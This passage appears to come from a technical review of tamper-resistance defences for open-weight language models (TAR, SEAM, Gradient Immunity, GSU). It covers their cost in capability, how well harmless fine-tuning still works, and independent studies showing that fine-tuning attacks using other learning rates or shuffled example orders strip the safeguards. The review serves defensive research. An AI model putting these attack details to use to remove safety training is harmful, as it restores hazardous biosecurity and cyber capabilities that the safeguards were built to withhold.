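The protected classifier did little better than guessing, which yields 10%. Across five forbidden datasets and five architectures, protection lowered accuracy on the original task by 1.8 to 4.2 points. That task's test set had only 500 images, so the fall from 99.6% to 96.2% means 19 errors instead of 2. The differences between these losses may therefore be mostly chance.

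Deng and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that larger networks are better able to combine protection with ordinary accuracy. The accuracy of their protected networks rose roughly with size, but the accuracy of the unprotected networks rose too. Protection lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the largest network, 4.2 in the smallest and between 3.6 and 4.2 in the others. Size made a clearer difference in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where the wide network lost much less accuracy than the small one.

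They also protected a diffusion model trained on small photographs of everyday objects from being fine-tuned to generate faces. Its error on the original images rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on faces, the protected model had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained on faces from random weights.

The protection slowed fine-tuning but did not always stop it. Under some other standard training settings, the classifier began to recover, and after 30 more passes over the data, two attacks reached 75.6% and 78.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was 10 to 13 points better than training from random weights, though Deng and colleagues estimated that it took about ten times the effort. The attacker's accuracy advantage had therefore shrunk but not disappeared, and the modest loss on the original task has to be weighed against that weaker protection.

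### How TAR trains a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR in August 2024 and revised the paper until February 2025. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The version that restricts biosecurity knowledge is trained as follows:

1. Install an initial safeguard. This step, called *random mapping*, pushes the model's internal activations on forbidden text towards fixed random vectors, while training it to keep predicting harmless text well.
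2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps. There are six simulated attacks to draw from, with different texts and learning rates.
3. At regular points along this run, measure the tamper-resistance loss on forbidden text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. Each point serves as a shorter attack, so one run does the work of several.
4. Average the gradients from these points to get $g_{\mathrm{TR}}$, and discard the copy.
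5. Compute the gradient $g_{\mathrm{retain}}$ of the retain loss on harmless text, using the original weights.
6. Update the original weights with both gradients:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\eta\,\big(\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,g_{\mathrm{TR}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,g_{\mathrm{retain}}\big)$$

Steps 2 to 6 repeat 750 times, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}=4$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}=1$. The defender therefore runs 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning to resist attacks that lasted 500 steps in the main tests. The work required eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation.

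Step 4 relies on an approximation. To find the exact gradient, the defender would have to know how a small change in the original weights affects the copy's weights 64 steps later. For a single attack step with learning rate $\alpha$ and loss $\ell$, this is

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta),\qquad \frac{d\theta'}{d\theta}=I-\alpha H$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. A run of 64 steps multiplies 64 such matrices, and for eight billion weights each $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries. There are ways to avoid writing the matrix out, but they still need a great deal of memory. TAR replaces the whole product with $I$. In other words, it assumes that shifting the original weights shifts the copy's final weights by the same amount. SOPHON uses a similar first-order approximation.

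The approximation can be far off. Suppose the loss curves so sharply in one direction that each attack step removes a tenth of any shift the defender has made. After 64 steps only about 0.1% of the shift remains, but the approximation treats all of it as remaining. TAR's gradient ignores how curvature affects the attacker's path, even though this partly determines how fast fine-tuning undoes a safeguard. The justification for the approximation is that it worked in the experiments.

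### Why TAR maximizes entropy

MLAC tries to raise the loss that the attacker is trying to lower. That loss is the *cross-entropy*, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. Deng and colleagues showed why this makes training unstable. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the resulting probability, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, then

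$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial z_i}=\hat y_i-y_i$$

In ordinary training the predictions improve, this gradient shrinks and the model settles. A defender who pushes the loss upwards makes the predictions worse, so the gradient grows instead. In Deng and colleagues' tests, some of these runs ended in values the computer could no longer represent. One of their solutions was to push the output towards equal probabilities for all $C$ options, which gives the gradient

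$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLU}}}{\partial z_i}=\hat y_i-\frac1C$$

This gradient is zero when every option has probability $1/C$, so training has a point at which it can stop.

TAR has the same target. It maximizes the *entropy* of the model's predictions after each simulated attack:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy of its next-token distribution cannot exceed $\log 128{,}256\approx 11.76$. A model at this maximum has a cross-entropy of 11.76 on any text.

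The upper limit on entropy also keeps a brief spike from inflating the average. Suppose the defender measures the attacker's cross-entropy at four points in a simulated run and gets 40, 4, 4 and 4. The average is 13, higher than in a run that stays at 11, even though the attacker has largely recovered by the second measurement. Tamirisa and colleagues saw this pattern when they maximized cross-entropy. The loss spiked in the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low afterwards. Entropy can't exceed 11.76, so its average can come close to that only if it is high at nearly every point. With the entropy loss, training eventually made the simulated attacks fail throughout all 64 steps.

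The lack of an upper limit cannot be the whole explanation, because they also capped the cross-entropy in this comparison, and the simulated attacker still recovered quickly. They report the difference as an experimental finding and don't prove its cause. The cause may be a version of the loophole in MLAC. Unlike a model that gives all answers equal probability, a model that reliably gives the correct answer a very low probability must still contain information about which answer is correct, and a few steps of fine-tuning could turn that low probability into a high one.

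The protection depended on keeping entropy high after the simulated attacks as well as before them. Tamirisa and colleagues trained another model to have high entropy on forbidden biology text without simulating any attacks. Its forget accuracy was 33.2% at release but averaged 65.8% after fine-tuning attacks, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%.

The resistance also lasted for more steps than the attacks simulated in training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, while the same attack on a model with an ordinary unlearning safeguard succeeded in fewer than 20 steps. Training against longer simulated attacks, over a tested range of 8 to 64 steps, generally kept the loss high for longer.

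### Capability lost on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues built a separate model for each of three subjects:

| Forbidden subject | Retain accuracy, unprotected | Retain accuracy, TAR | Forget accuracy, unprotected | Forget accuracy, TAR, before attack | Forget accuracy, TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
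| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The last column averages 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The biosecurity model lost the most retained knowledge, 12.6 points, but the unprotected model also scored highest on that subject. After the attacks, the biosecurity model's forget accuracy was 35.3 points below the unprotected model's, compared with 20.7 points for chemistry and 17.8 for cybersecurity. The chemistry model also used a lower resistance weight (3 instead of 4), so the three losses don't show which subject is hardest to protect.

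Ordinary unlearning reduced capability much less than TAR did. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test, lowered forget accuracy in biosecurity to 31.2% and kept retain accuracy at 65.8%, but attacks raised its forget accuracy to 64.9%. TAR's retain accuracy was 11.1 points lower than RMU's, and its forget accuracy after attack was 29.7 points lower. Both methods hid the knowledge about equally well at release, so almost all of TAR's additional loss of capability was associated with making the safeguard withstand attacks.

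The average after attack can hide individual failures, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that one family of attacks defeated TAR in their early tests. Independent groups later re-examined such safeguards, for example in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). *TamperBench* (2026) found that the defences it tested were largely unsuccessful.

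TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. This version trained the model to keep preferring refusal to compliance after simulated attacks. After real attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the unprotected one. The protected model also scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model grades out of 10, while the unprotected model scored 8.1. The protected model's score was lower even after 100 extra training steps intended to restore its conversational ability.

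The refusal version of TAR brought an 8.6-point improvement after attack, but it lost conversational ability and was easier to misuse at release. Before any fine-tuning, it complied with 31.4% of harmful prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 14.7% for the unprotected model. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they prioritized safety after tampering, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

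The losses are larger than in the small-model experiments, but the tests were also broader. Henderson et al. and Deng et al. trained their models directly on the task they wanted to keep and then tested that same task. TAR's harmless training text was general biology and chat instructions, while its retain test covered dozens of school and professional subjects. A skill is easier to preserve when the model is trained on it throughout.

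Earlier methods did worse on the same large model. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, and the resulting biosecurity model had 49.1% retain accuracy and 50.6% forget accuracy after attack. Their adaptation of SOPHON had 27.2% retain accuracy, close to guessing. These results suggest that the small losses in the earlier experiments would not have carried over to larger models. But the results depend on how well a rival team adapted the methods, and the SOPHON version did not use the loss that pushes outputs towards equal probabilities.

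### Which part of training caused the loss

To find out which parts of TAR mattered, Tamirisa and colleagues left them out one at a time. The retain accuracies for biosecurity were:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Points below unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 67.3% | 0 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 7.6 |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5% | 4.8 |
| Both, $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}=1$ | 62.5% | 4.8 |
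| Both, $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}=4$ | 54.7% | 12.6 |

The final model lost 12.6 points, 7.6 of them before adversarial training began. The remaining 5.0 points are close to the 4.8 lost with adversarial training alone, so the losses from the two parts appear to add up.

The result for $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}=1$ contradicts this. That model had the same initial safeguard, yet its retain accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the safeguard alone. Adversarial training must have restored some of the lost capability, probably because every outer step also trains the model on harmless text. The final loss of capability therefore depended heavily on how much weight the defender gave to tamper resistance.

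Some of the initial damage may also have been unnecessary. RMU and another unlearning method, LLMU, hid the biosecurity knowledge about as well before attack but lowered retain accuracy by only 1.5 and 1.8 points. Starting TAR from one of them might have preserved more capability, if adversarial training worked equally well from there.

Removing the retain-loss term that keeps activations on harmless text close to their earlier values lowered retain accuracy to 49.6%, about 5 points below the full method. Using different harmless text might also change the result.

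These comparisons lack a control model that received the same extra training on harmless text but no safeguard. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct carefully, and any further training on a narrower mix of text could lower its general knowledge. Some of the 12.6 points might therefore come from the extra training and not from tamper resistance, just as part of the gap for robust image classifiers came from comparing different architectures.

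### Why two settings do not establish a frontier

Raising $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 lowered retain accuracy by 7.8 points and forget accuracy after attack by 4.7. Tamirisa and colleagues describe this as a balance between tamper resistance and capability, similar to the trade-off in vision models. Each setting is better on one measure, as expected from a trade-off, but neither is necessarily on the trade-off frontier, because a third model might be better than both.

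Two settings are also too few to show how resistance and capability change between them. A weight of 2 might provide most of the extra resistance while losing little capability, or it might provide little extra resistance while losing much of the capability. Zhang and colleagues had trained image classifiers at seven settings of TRADES, enough to see that further increases in the weight added less and less robustness.

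Chance could account for some of the 4.7-point difference in forget accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times and averaged the results, which reduces the noise from the attacks. The averages do not show how much the result would vary if they retrained the protected model from scratch.

Other choices had a larger effect than the weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ did. In an earlier version of the paper, adding to training a simulated form of one attack that had broken previous models lowered average forget accuracy after attack from 50.2% to 31.3%. This 18.9-point improvement is four times the difference between the results for the two weights.

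The cybersecurity results also changed between the earlier version and the final one. Retain accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.7%, and forget accuracy after attack fell from 29.5% to 28.6%. The set of test attacks had changed too, so the two forget accuracies are not strictly comparable. But retain accuracy does not depend on those attacks, and it rose with no visible loss of resistance. The earlier cybersecurity model was therefore probably not on the frontier, and the biosecurity models may not be either.

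## 2023 to 2026: how well protected models accept harmless fine-tuning

TAR's retain accuracy measures the model's capability at release, not how well an honest user could fine-tune it on something new. Researchers have measured this benign fine-tunability much less often. Their results are mostly encouraging, but most of the harmless tasks were far from the restricted subject, and some tests had no unprotected model for comparison.

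### Why trainability is a separate condition

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a successful defence: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. A model counts as stable only if protection has not made it easier to misuse through prompts. Generalization means that the resistance extends to harmful examples the defender did not have. In a hard test of this, the defender trains against toxic text and the attacker fine-tunes on answers to harmful questions.

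Stability, which concerns the model as released, does not guarantee trainability, because two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, give a small example. Suppose that a network's output for some input is $wu$, the product of two weights, and that fine-tuning should raise this output to 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(wu-1)^2$. Two released models both have $w=0$, so both output 0, but $u$ is 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $\eta u$ and leaves $u$ as it was. The new output is

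$$wu=\eta u^2$$

This is $\eta$ for the model with $u=1$ and $0.01\eta$ for the other, which learns a hundred times more slowly at first. Testing the two models' outputs at release could not reveal the difference. Li and colleagues use the example to explain why a model that hides a forbidden skill may quickly relearn it. The same calculation applies to a harmless skill if a defence accidentally shrinks the weights that the skill depends on.

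Rosati and colleagues treat trainability, the ability to fine-tune a protected model on harmless tasks, as optional. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) requires it, defining an immunized model as one that is difficult to fine-tune on the harmful task but not on other tasks.

Rosati and colleagues also advise testing trainability on tasks that a model does badly without extra training, such as producing structured data from text. If the model already does a task well, there is little improvement to compare.

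### TAR's economics test

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts for two passes over the data. They measured economics accuracy on MMLU's high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions, and checked whether the forbidden knowledge had come back:

| Restricted subject | Economics accuracy, before | Economics accuracy, after | Forget accuracy, before | Forget accuracy, after |
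|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemical security | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models improved at economics, so TAR does not block all learning. Their forget accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the test did not include an unprotected Llama-3-8B trained on the same texts, so it cannot show whether TAR slows learning or lowers the score a user can reach.

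The missing comparison also makes the five-point gain hard to interpret. The biosecurity model had lost 12.6 points of retain accuracy during protection, and some of that loss may have been in economics. Fine-tuning might have taught the model new economics or only restored what protection had damaged.

The learning rate was $2\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in the 1,000-step biosecurity attack that TAR withstood. A low rate is a reasonable choice for a user who wants to preserve a model's other skills, but the result may not hold at higher rates. The test also measured scores only before and after fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence of how quickly the models learned.

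When TAR kept forget accuracy low after an attack, the attacked model also did badly on the retained subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable when an attacker has to deal with the damage, but they warn that a harmless user whose data contain restricted material could end up with the same damaged model. Such users must keep that material out, which may be difficult. After TAR's first release, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that their own supposedly harmless chat data contained a significant amount of restricted content. A hospital training a model on its infection records would probably find it even harder to separate restricted material from harmless material.

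### Models that destroy themselves under attack

The damage to general ability was a side effect of TAR. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method that deliberately makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker gains nothing useful.

SEAM compares two gradients at the current weights: $g_a$, computed on harmful examples, and $g_b$, computed on harmless ones. Part of the training loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

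$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}=\frac{\langle g_a,g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

Minimizing this term makes the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's step moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the harmless loss by about $-\eta\langle g_a,g_b\rangle$. This change is positive when the gradients are opposed, so each step towards the harmful skill makes the model worse at harmless tasks. An honest user's step, $-\eta g_b$, still lowers the harmless loss by about $\eta\lVert g_b\rVert^2$, so to a first approximation SEAM does not obstruct harmless learning.

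A second term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. Without this third term, the protected model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight chat model, and measured general ability by the average score on four standard tests, including MMLU. Protection lowered this average only from 51.6% to 50.8%. After 250 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the protected model averaged 47.9% at a low learning rate and 25.8% at five times that rate. The unprotected model stayed near 50% in both attacks and became very harmful, while the SEAM model's harmfulness score stayed below 3%.

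For harmless fine-tuning, they trained the protected and unprotected models on the same four tasks:

| Task | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news articles by topic (AG News) | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4% | 43.7% |

The SEAM test is better evidence than TAR's economics test because it includes an unprotected model for comparison and covers several kinds of task. The protected model did better on two tasks and worse on the other two, so there is no sign of a general loss. The lower mathematics score could be chance, or it could mean that protection impairs harder skills more. The final scores alone also don't show whether the SEAM model needed more steps to reach them.

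A further experiment used a task much closer to the restricted material. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. They then measured how often the models refused safe and unsafe requests in a separate test:

| Model | Safe requests refused, before | Safe requests refused, after | Unsafe requests refused, before | Unsafe requests refused, after |
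|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 24% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| SEAM | 16% | 8% | 100% | 98% |

Both models refused fewer safe requests after training, by 10 and 8 points. The SEAM model also kept more of its correct refusals, and its general ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. A user can therefore train it on some sensitive subjects without triggering the collapse. However, the experiment tested only willingness to answer, and teaching the model new technical knowledge near a restricted subject may give a different result.

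### A few harmful examples in a harmless dataset

Large datasets are rarely clean, so an honest user might trigger SEAM's collapse by accident. The gradients suggest how much contamination this would take. Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples is harmful, and that the two gradients are equally long and exactly opposed, so that $g_a=-g_b$. The average gradient is then

$$(1-p)\,g_b+p\,g_a=(1-2p)\,g_b$$

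The model learns the harmless task at 90% of the normal speed when 5% of the examples are harmful, and at 60% of the normal speed when 20% are. General ability starts to fall only when more than half of the examples are harmful. This threshold is lower if harmful examples have larger gradients. If their gradients are ten times as large, the average gradient becomes $(1-11p)\,g_b$, where $p$ is the fraction of harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient on harmless ones, and general ability starts to fall when $p$ exceeds about 9%.

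Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing harmful examples into Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers:

| Harmful share | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, unprotected | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 51.5% | 50.8% |

The SEAM model did not collapse even when a fifth of the examples were harmful, and it remained far less harmful than the unprotected model. This is a good result for an honest user with slightly contaminated data. But the general tests do not measure how well the model learned from the harmless examples, which is what the user wanted, and the calculation above predicts that this learning would slow down first. The experiment also used only one moderate attack setting, and SEAM collapsed much more severely at higher learning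 rates.

The warning about TAR still applies despite these results, because TAR hides knowledge by a different mechanism. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report how much restricted material a TAR model can tolerate in otherwise harmless data.

### Gradient Immunity: stopping harmful gradients at a gate

SEAM lets harmful updates through and makes them destructive. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, instead try to stop harmful updates from reaching most of the weights. They insert a fixed component after the model's last main layer. It barely changes the outputs but can set the gradient passed back to the layers before it to zero.

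The decision depends on $h$, the model's internal representation of an example. Huang and colleagues collect these representations for known harmful examples and find the directions in which they barely extend. A matrix $W$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in those directions, and the gate blocks an example if

$$\frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\le\tau$$

Suppose harmful representations in two dimensions lie close to the horizontal axis, so $W$ keeps only the vertical part. The harmful example $(1,0)$ has a ratio of 0, and the harmless example $(0.6,0.8)$ has a ratio of 0.8. A threshold $\tau$ of 0.2 separates them. But if another harmful example has a ratio of 0.5, the defender has to raise $\tau$ to 0.5 to block it, and the gate then also blocks every harmless example with a lower ratio.

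Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block all of their harmful reference examples, and measured the share of harmless examples that still got through:

| Model | JailbreakBench | HarmfulBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The columns name the collections of harmful examples used to build each gate. With the gates built from BeaverTails, between a fifth and a third of the harmless examples could not train the layers before the gate. The gate blocks examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model, so it might block most of a dataset on a sensitive subject such as drug safety. A user could make up for random losses with more data, but additional examples on such a subject might be blocked too. The share let through therefore doesn't measure how well a model learns, and these experiments don't compare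 task scores after harmless training with those of an unprotected model.

Harmless training could also shift the internal representations until the gate stops working. To check this, Huang and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca for four passes over the data, adjusting the threshold during training so that it still blocked 95% of the harmful examples. The gate let through at least 95% of harmless examples in five of the six combinations of model and harmful dataset, and more than 75% in the sixth, so harmful and harmless examples stayed distinguishable. But the provider of a released model cannot keep adjusting the threshold, and the test does not show that a fixed one would keep protecting the model.

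The protection depends on strong assumptions. The share of harmful requests that succeeded did not rise after harmful fine-tuning in any of the six settings, but the attackers used only examples that the gate already blocked. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples the gate does not block gradually change the representations it relies on. They also assume that the provider can prevent users from removing or replacing the gate. An ordinary open-weight release gives users control of every component, so these results apply to a partly locked model.

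### Gradient Sealing: weakening the paths that harmful learning uses

Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), the method of Li and colleagues, leaves all the weights open and needs no locked component. It works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on forbidden examples, and record which internal units become more active.
2. Discard the copy and return to the original weights.
3. Train the original model to keep the selected units strongly negative on forbidden text, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ones.

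The last stage relies on the slope of these units' activation function, which multiplies the gradient passing through them. In the Llama and Qwen models, this slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 but only about −0.05 at −4, so pushing a unit's input from 0 down to −4 reduces the size of its gradient by about 90%. In the released Qwen3.5-2B model, the average size of the slope in the selected units fell by only 23% on the attacker's text and 11% on harmless text. GSU thus affected both kinds of learning, but it affected harmful learning more.

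The method resembles one that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, which is also designed to keep harmful gradients small near the released weights. They report that their protected models remain largely trainable.

Li and colleagues tested harmless learning with economics texts, as Tamirisa and colleagues had done, but trained an unprotected version of each model in the same way. The protected models had GSU training against learning facts about a set of invented authors. The table shows the loss on held-out economics texts and the accuracy on the same two MMLU subjects, before and after two passes over the data:

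| Model | Version | Loss, before | Loss, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | unprotected | 2.764 | 2.499 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSU | 2.777 | 2.503 | 43.5% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | unprotected | 2.571 | 2.300 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSU | 2.590 | 2.303 | 60.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | unprotected | 2.473 | 2.212 | 65.2% | 64.4% |
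| Qwen3.5-2B | GSU | 2.541 | 2.217 | 66.0% | 64.1% |

All three protected models finished with a loss within 0.005 of their unprotected versions, so GSU barely hindered honest users on this task.

The results also show why TAR's test needed an unprotected model as a control. The protected Llama-3.2-3B gained 2.7 points of accuracy and the unprotected one only 1.1, because protection had lowered the starting score. Without the control, readers might have thought the protected model learned unusually well, when most of its gain was recovery. Qwen3.5-2B became less accurate in both versions, and without the control, readers might have blamed GSU for the drop. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the versions may be chance.

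Harmless training did not remove the protection either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on economics and then attacked it with facts about the invented authors. They measured the share of each answer that the model predicted correctly, counting back from the end. After the attack, that share was 5.1% for the protected model and 6.5% for the unprotected one. Without the economics training, the figures were 5.4% and 6.9%, so the gap hardly changed.

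This gap is small because even the unprotected model learned very little from the attack. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, which learned the facts easily, GSU gave no protection against new facts about the same authors. After five passes over the attacker's data, the protected model scored 92.9% and the unprotected one 90.9%. A defence that does not slow harmful learning is unlikely to slow harmless learning, so good trainability is a strength only if the same model also resists attack.

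### What a fair test would require

A fair test fine-tunes a protected and an unprotected model on the same harmless data, with the same maximum number of steps. It tries the same list of learning rates on each model and keeps the best rate for each. In the two-weight example, a learning rate a hundred times higher would cancel the hundredfold slowdown. In a real model, a higher rate might also work, or it might make other parts of the model unstable, and a test at a single rate cannot distinguish these cases.

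The test should also record scores throughout training. Suppose an unprotected model reaches 70% accuracy after 200 steps and a protected one after 600, and both finish at 75% after 1,000. Comparing only their final scores would show no effect from protection, although the protected model needed three times as many steps to reach 70%. Dividing the protected model's step count by the unprotected model's at several accuracy levels would measure the slowdown.

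Finally, the tasks should get steadily closer to the restricted subject, because tasks similar to it are likely to depend on the same weights. For a model with a biosecurity safeguard, they might start with economics, then move to school chemistry, college biology, and permitted questions about viruses. After each task, the tester should attack the model again to see how much protection remains.

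| Method | Unprotected model trained the same way | Harmless tasks | Closeness to the restricted subject | Scores during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | no | economics | distant | before and after only |
| SEAM | yes | four ordinary tasks, plus sensitive prompts | distant, except for the prompts | final scores for the four tasks |
| Gradient Immunity | no | general instructions | mostly distant | share let through, but no task scores |
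| GSU | yes | economics | distant | before, midway and after |

None of these studies meets the whole standard. SEAM covers the widest range of tasks, and GSU has the closest comparison of learning over time, though it uses one learning rate and only three measurements per run. In their harmless fine-tuning tests, neither TAR nor GSU trained a biosecurity-protected model on permitted biology, where an honest user's updates would be hardest to distinguish from an attacker's.

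## 2024 to 2026: independent tests of protection and its price

Most results for tamper-resistant models so far come from the groups that built the models and chose the attacks. Qi and colleagues published an independent re-examination in December 2024, and several larger comparisons followed in 2026. In most of these tests, the protection disappeared once the attacker changed a small detail or trained for longer. The loss of general capability often remained, because it was already present when the model was released.

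### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem years earlier. An attack such as PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier is no harder to fool. For example, if a classifier adds fresh random noise to every input, its gradient points in a different direction each time and PGD makes little progress. But an attacker can recover a useful direction by averaging many of these gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many defences only hid the gradient, and that their apparent robustness disappeared under better tests.

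Fine-tuning also follows a gradient, so a defence of the weights can fail similarly. It may stall harmful fine-tuning at one learning rate, or with one order of the training examples, but still let an attacker recover the knowledge by trying another.

### Repeating the original attacks

Qi and colleagues tested TAR and representation noising (RepNoise), a 2024 defence that pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed it could resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

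The researchers retested RepNoise with the released model, data, code, settings and scoring, and changed only the order of the attacker's examples, which they shuffled at random. They ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of these runs, so the original experiment was reproducible. But at two learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biosecurity model, five times each, and found that a different random order could be enough to defeat TAR as well.

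An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so protection that fails occasionally is weaker than its average result suggests. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent runs succeeds with probability $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. Suppose three runs against a protected model bring its forget accuracy to 27%, 28% and 62%. The attacker will use the model that scores 62%, even though the average of 39% looks like fairly good protection. Tamirisa and colleagues report averages of this kind for forget accuracy after attack.

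Other small changes made a large difference, including using another software implementation of the same attack and slightly rewording the text around the test questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that "unlearned" information often remains in the model and is easy to recover. They recommend that developers make narrower claims, like those for burglar-resistant safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools.

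### Corrections to the TAR results

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the examples mattered, and traced their earlier results to a software fault. A library had replaced the random seeds they set with a default, so their test attacks presented the examples only in orders already used in the simulated attacks during training. The tests therefore did not measure how well the protection held against new orders.

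With the fault corrected, the outcome of 1,000-step attacks varied with the order, but TAR consistently resisted nearly all attacks for 500 steps. The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. TAR can withstand a 1,000-step attack when the order is favourable, as it did in the original tests, but a defender can't rely on that.

They also removed the restricted material from their chat data. With that material included, the retain loss had rewarded the model for predicting some of the text it was meant to forget. This left a weakness that an attacker could exploit with prompts alone. Models trained on the cleaned data no longer showed this weakness.

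The corrected biosecurity model still loses 12.6 points of retain accuracy in exchange for protection, but the evidence that this protection is consistent now covers 500 steps.

Casper and colleagues note that research on defences often reports resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by outsiders the best defence withstood several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be a greater obstacle, but they are unsure of this.

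### The same defences at other learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten earlier defences at five learning rates in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026). The comparison was a baseline for their own method, SpecDef, so they had a reason to want the older defences to fail. But several of the researchers had also developed one of those defences, RepNoise, and it did no better than the others.

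Each attack tried to restore biosecurity knowledge. They counted the training steps until the model scored above 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, and averaged three runs. These are the results for four of the models at the lowest, middle and highest learning rates:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps, lowest rate | Steps, middle rate | Steps, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
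| RMU | 25.9% | not reached in 510 | 33 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached in 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached in 510 | 76 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, TAR's accuracy had risen only to 30.7% after 510 steps, so a developer who tested only that rate would have concluded that the safeguard was almost unbreakable. At the highest rate, the attacker needed 66 steps to break it. All ten defences failed at that rate, with averages ranging from 20 to 126 steps.

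TAR slowed the attacker down, but only by a few dozen training steps. An attacker who chose the best learning rate for each model needed 66 steps to reach 60% on the TAR model and 10 on the unprotected model, though the unprotected model also started much closer to 60%.

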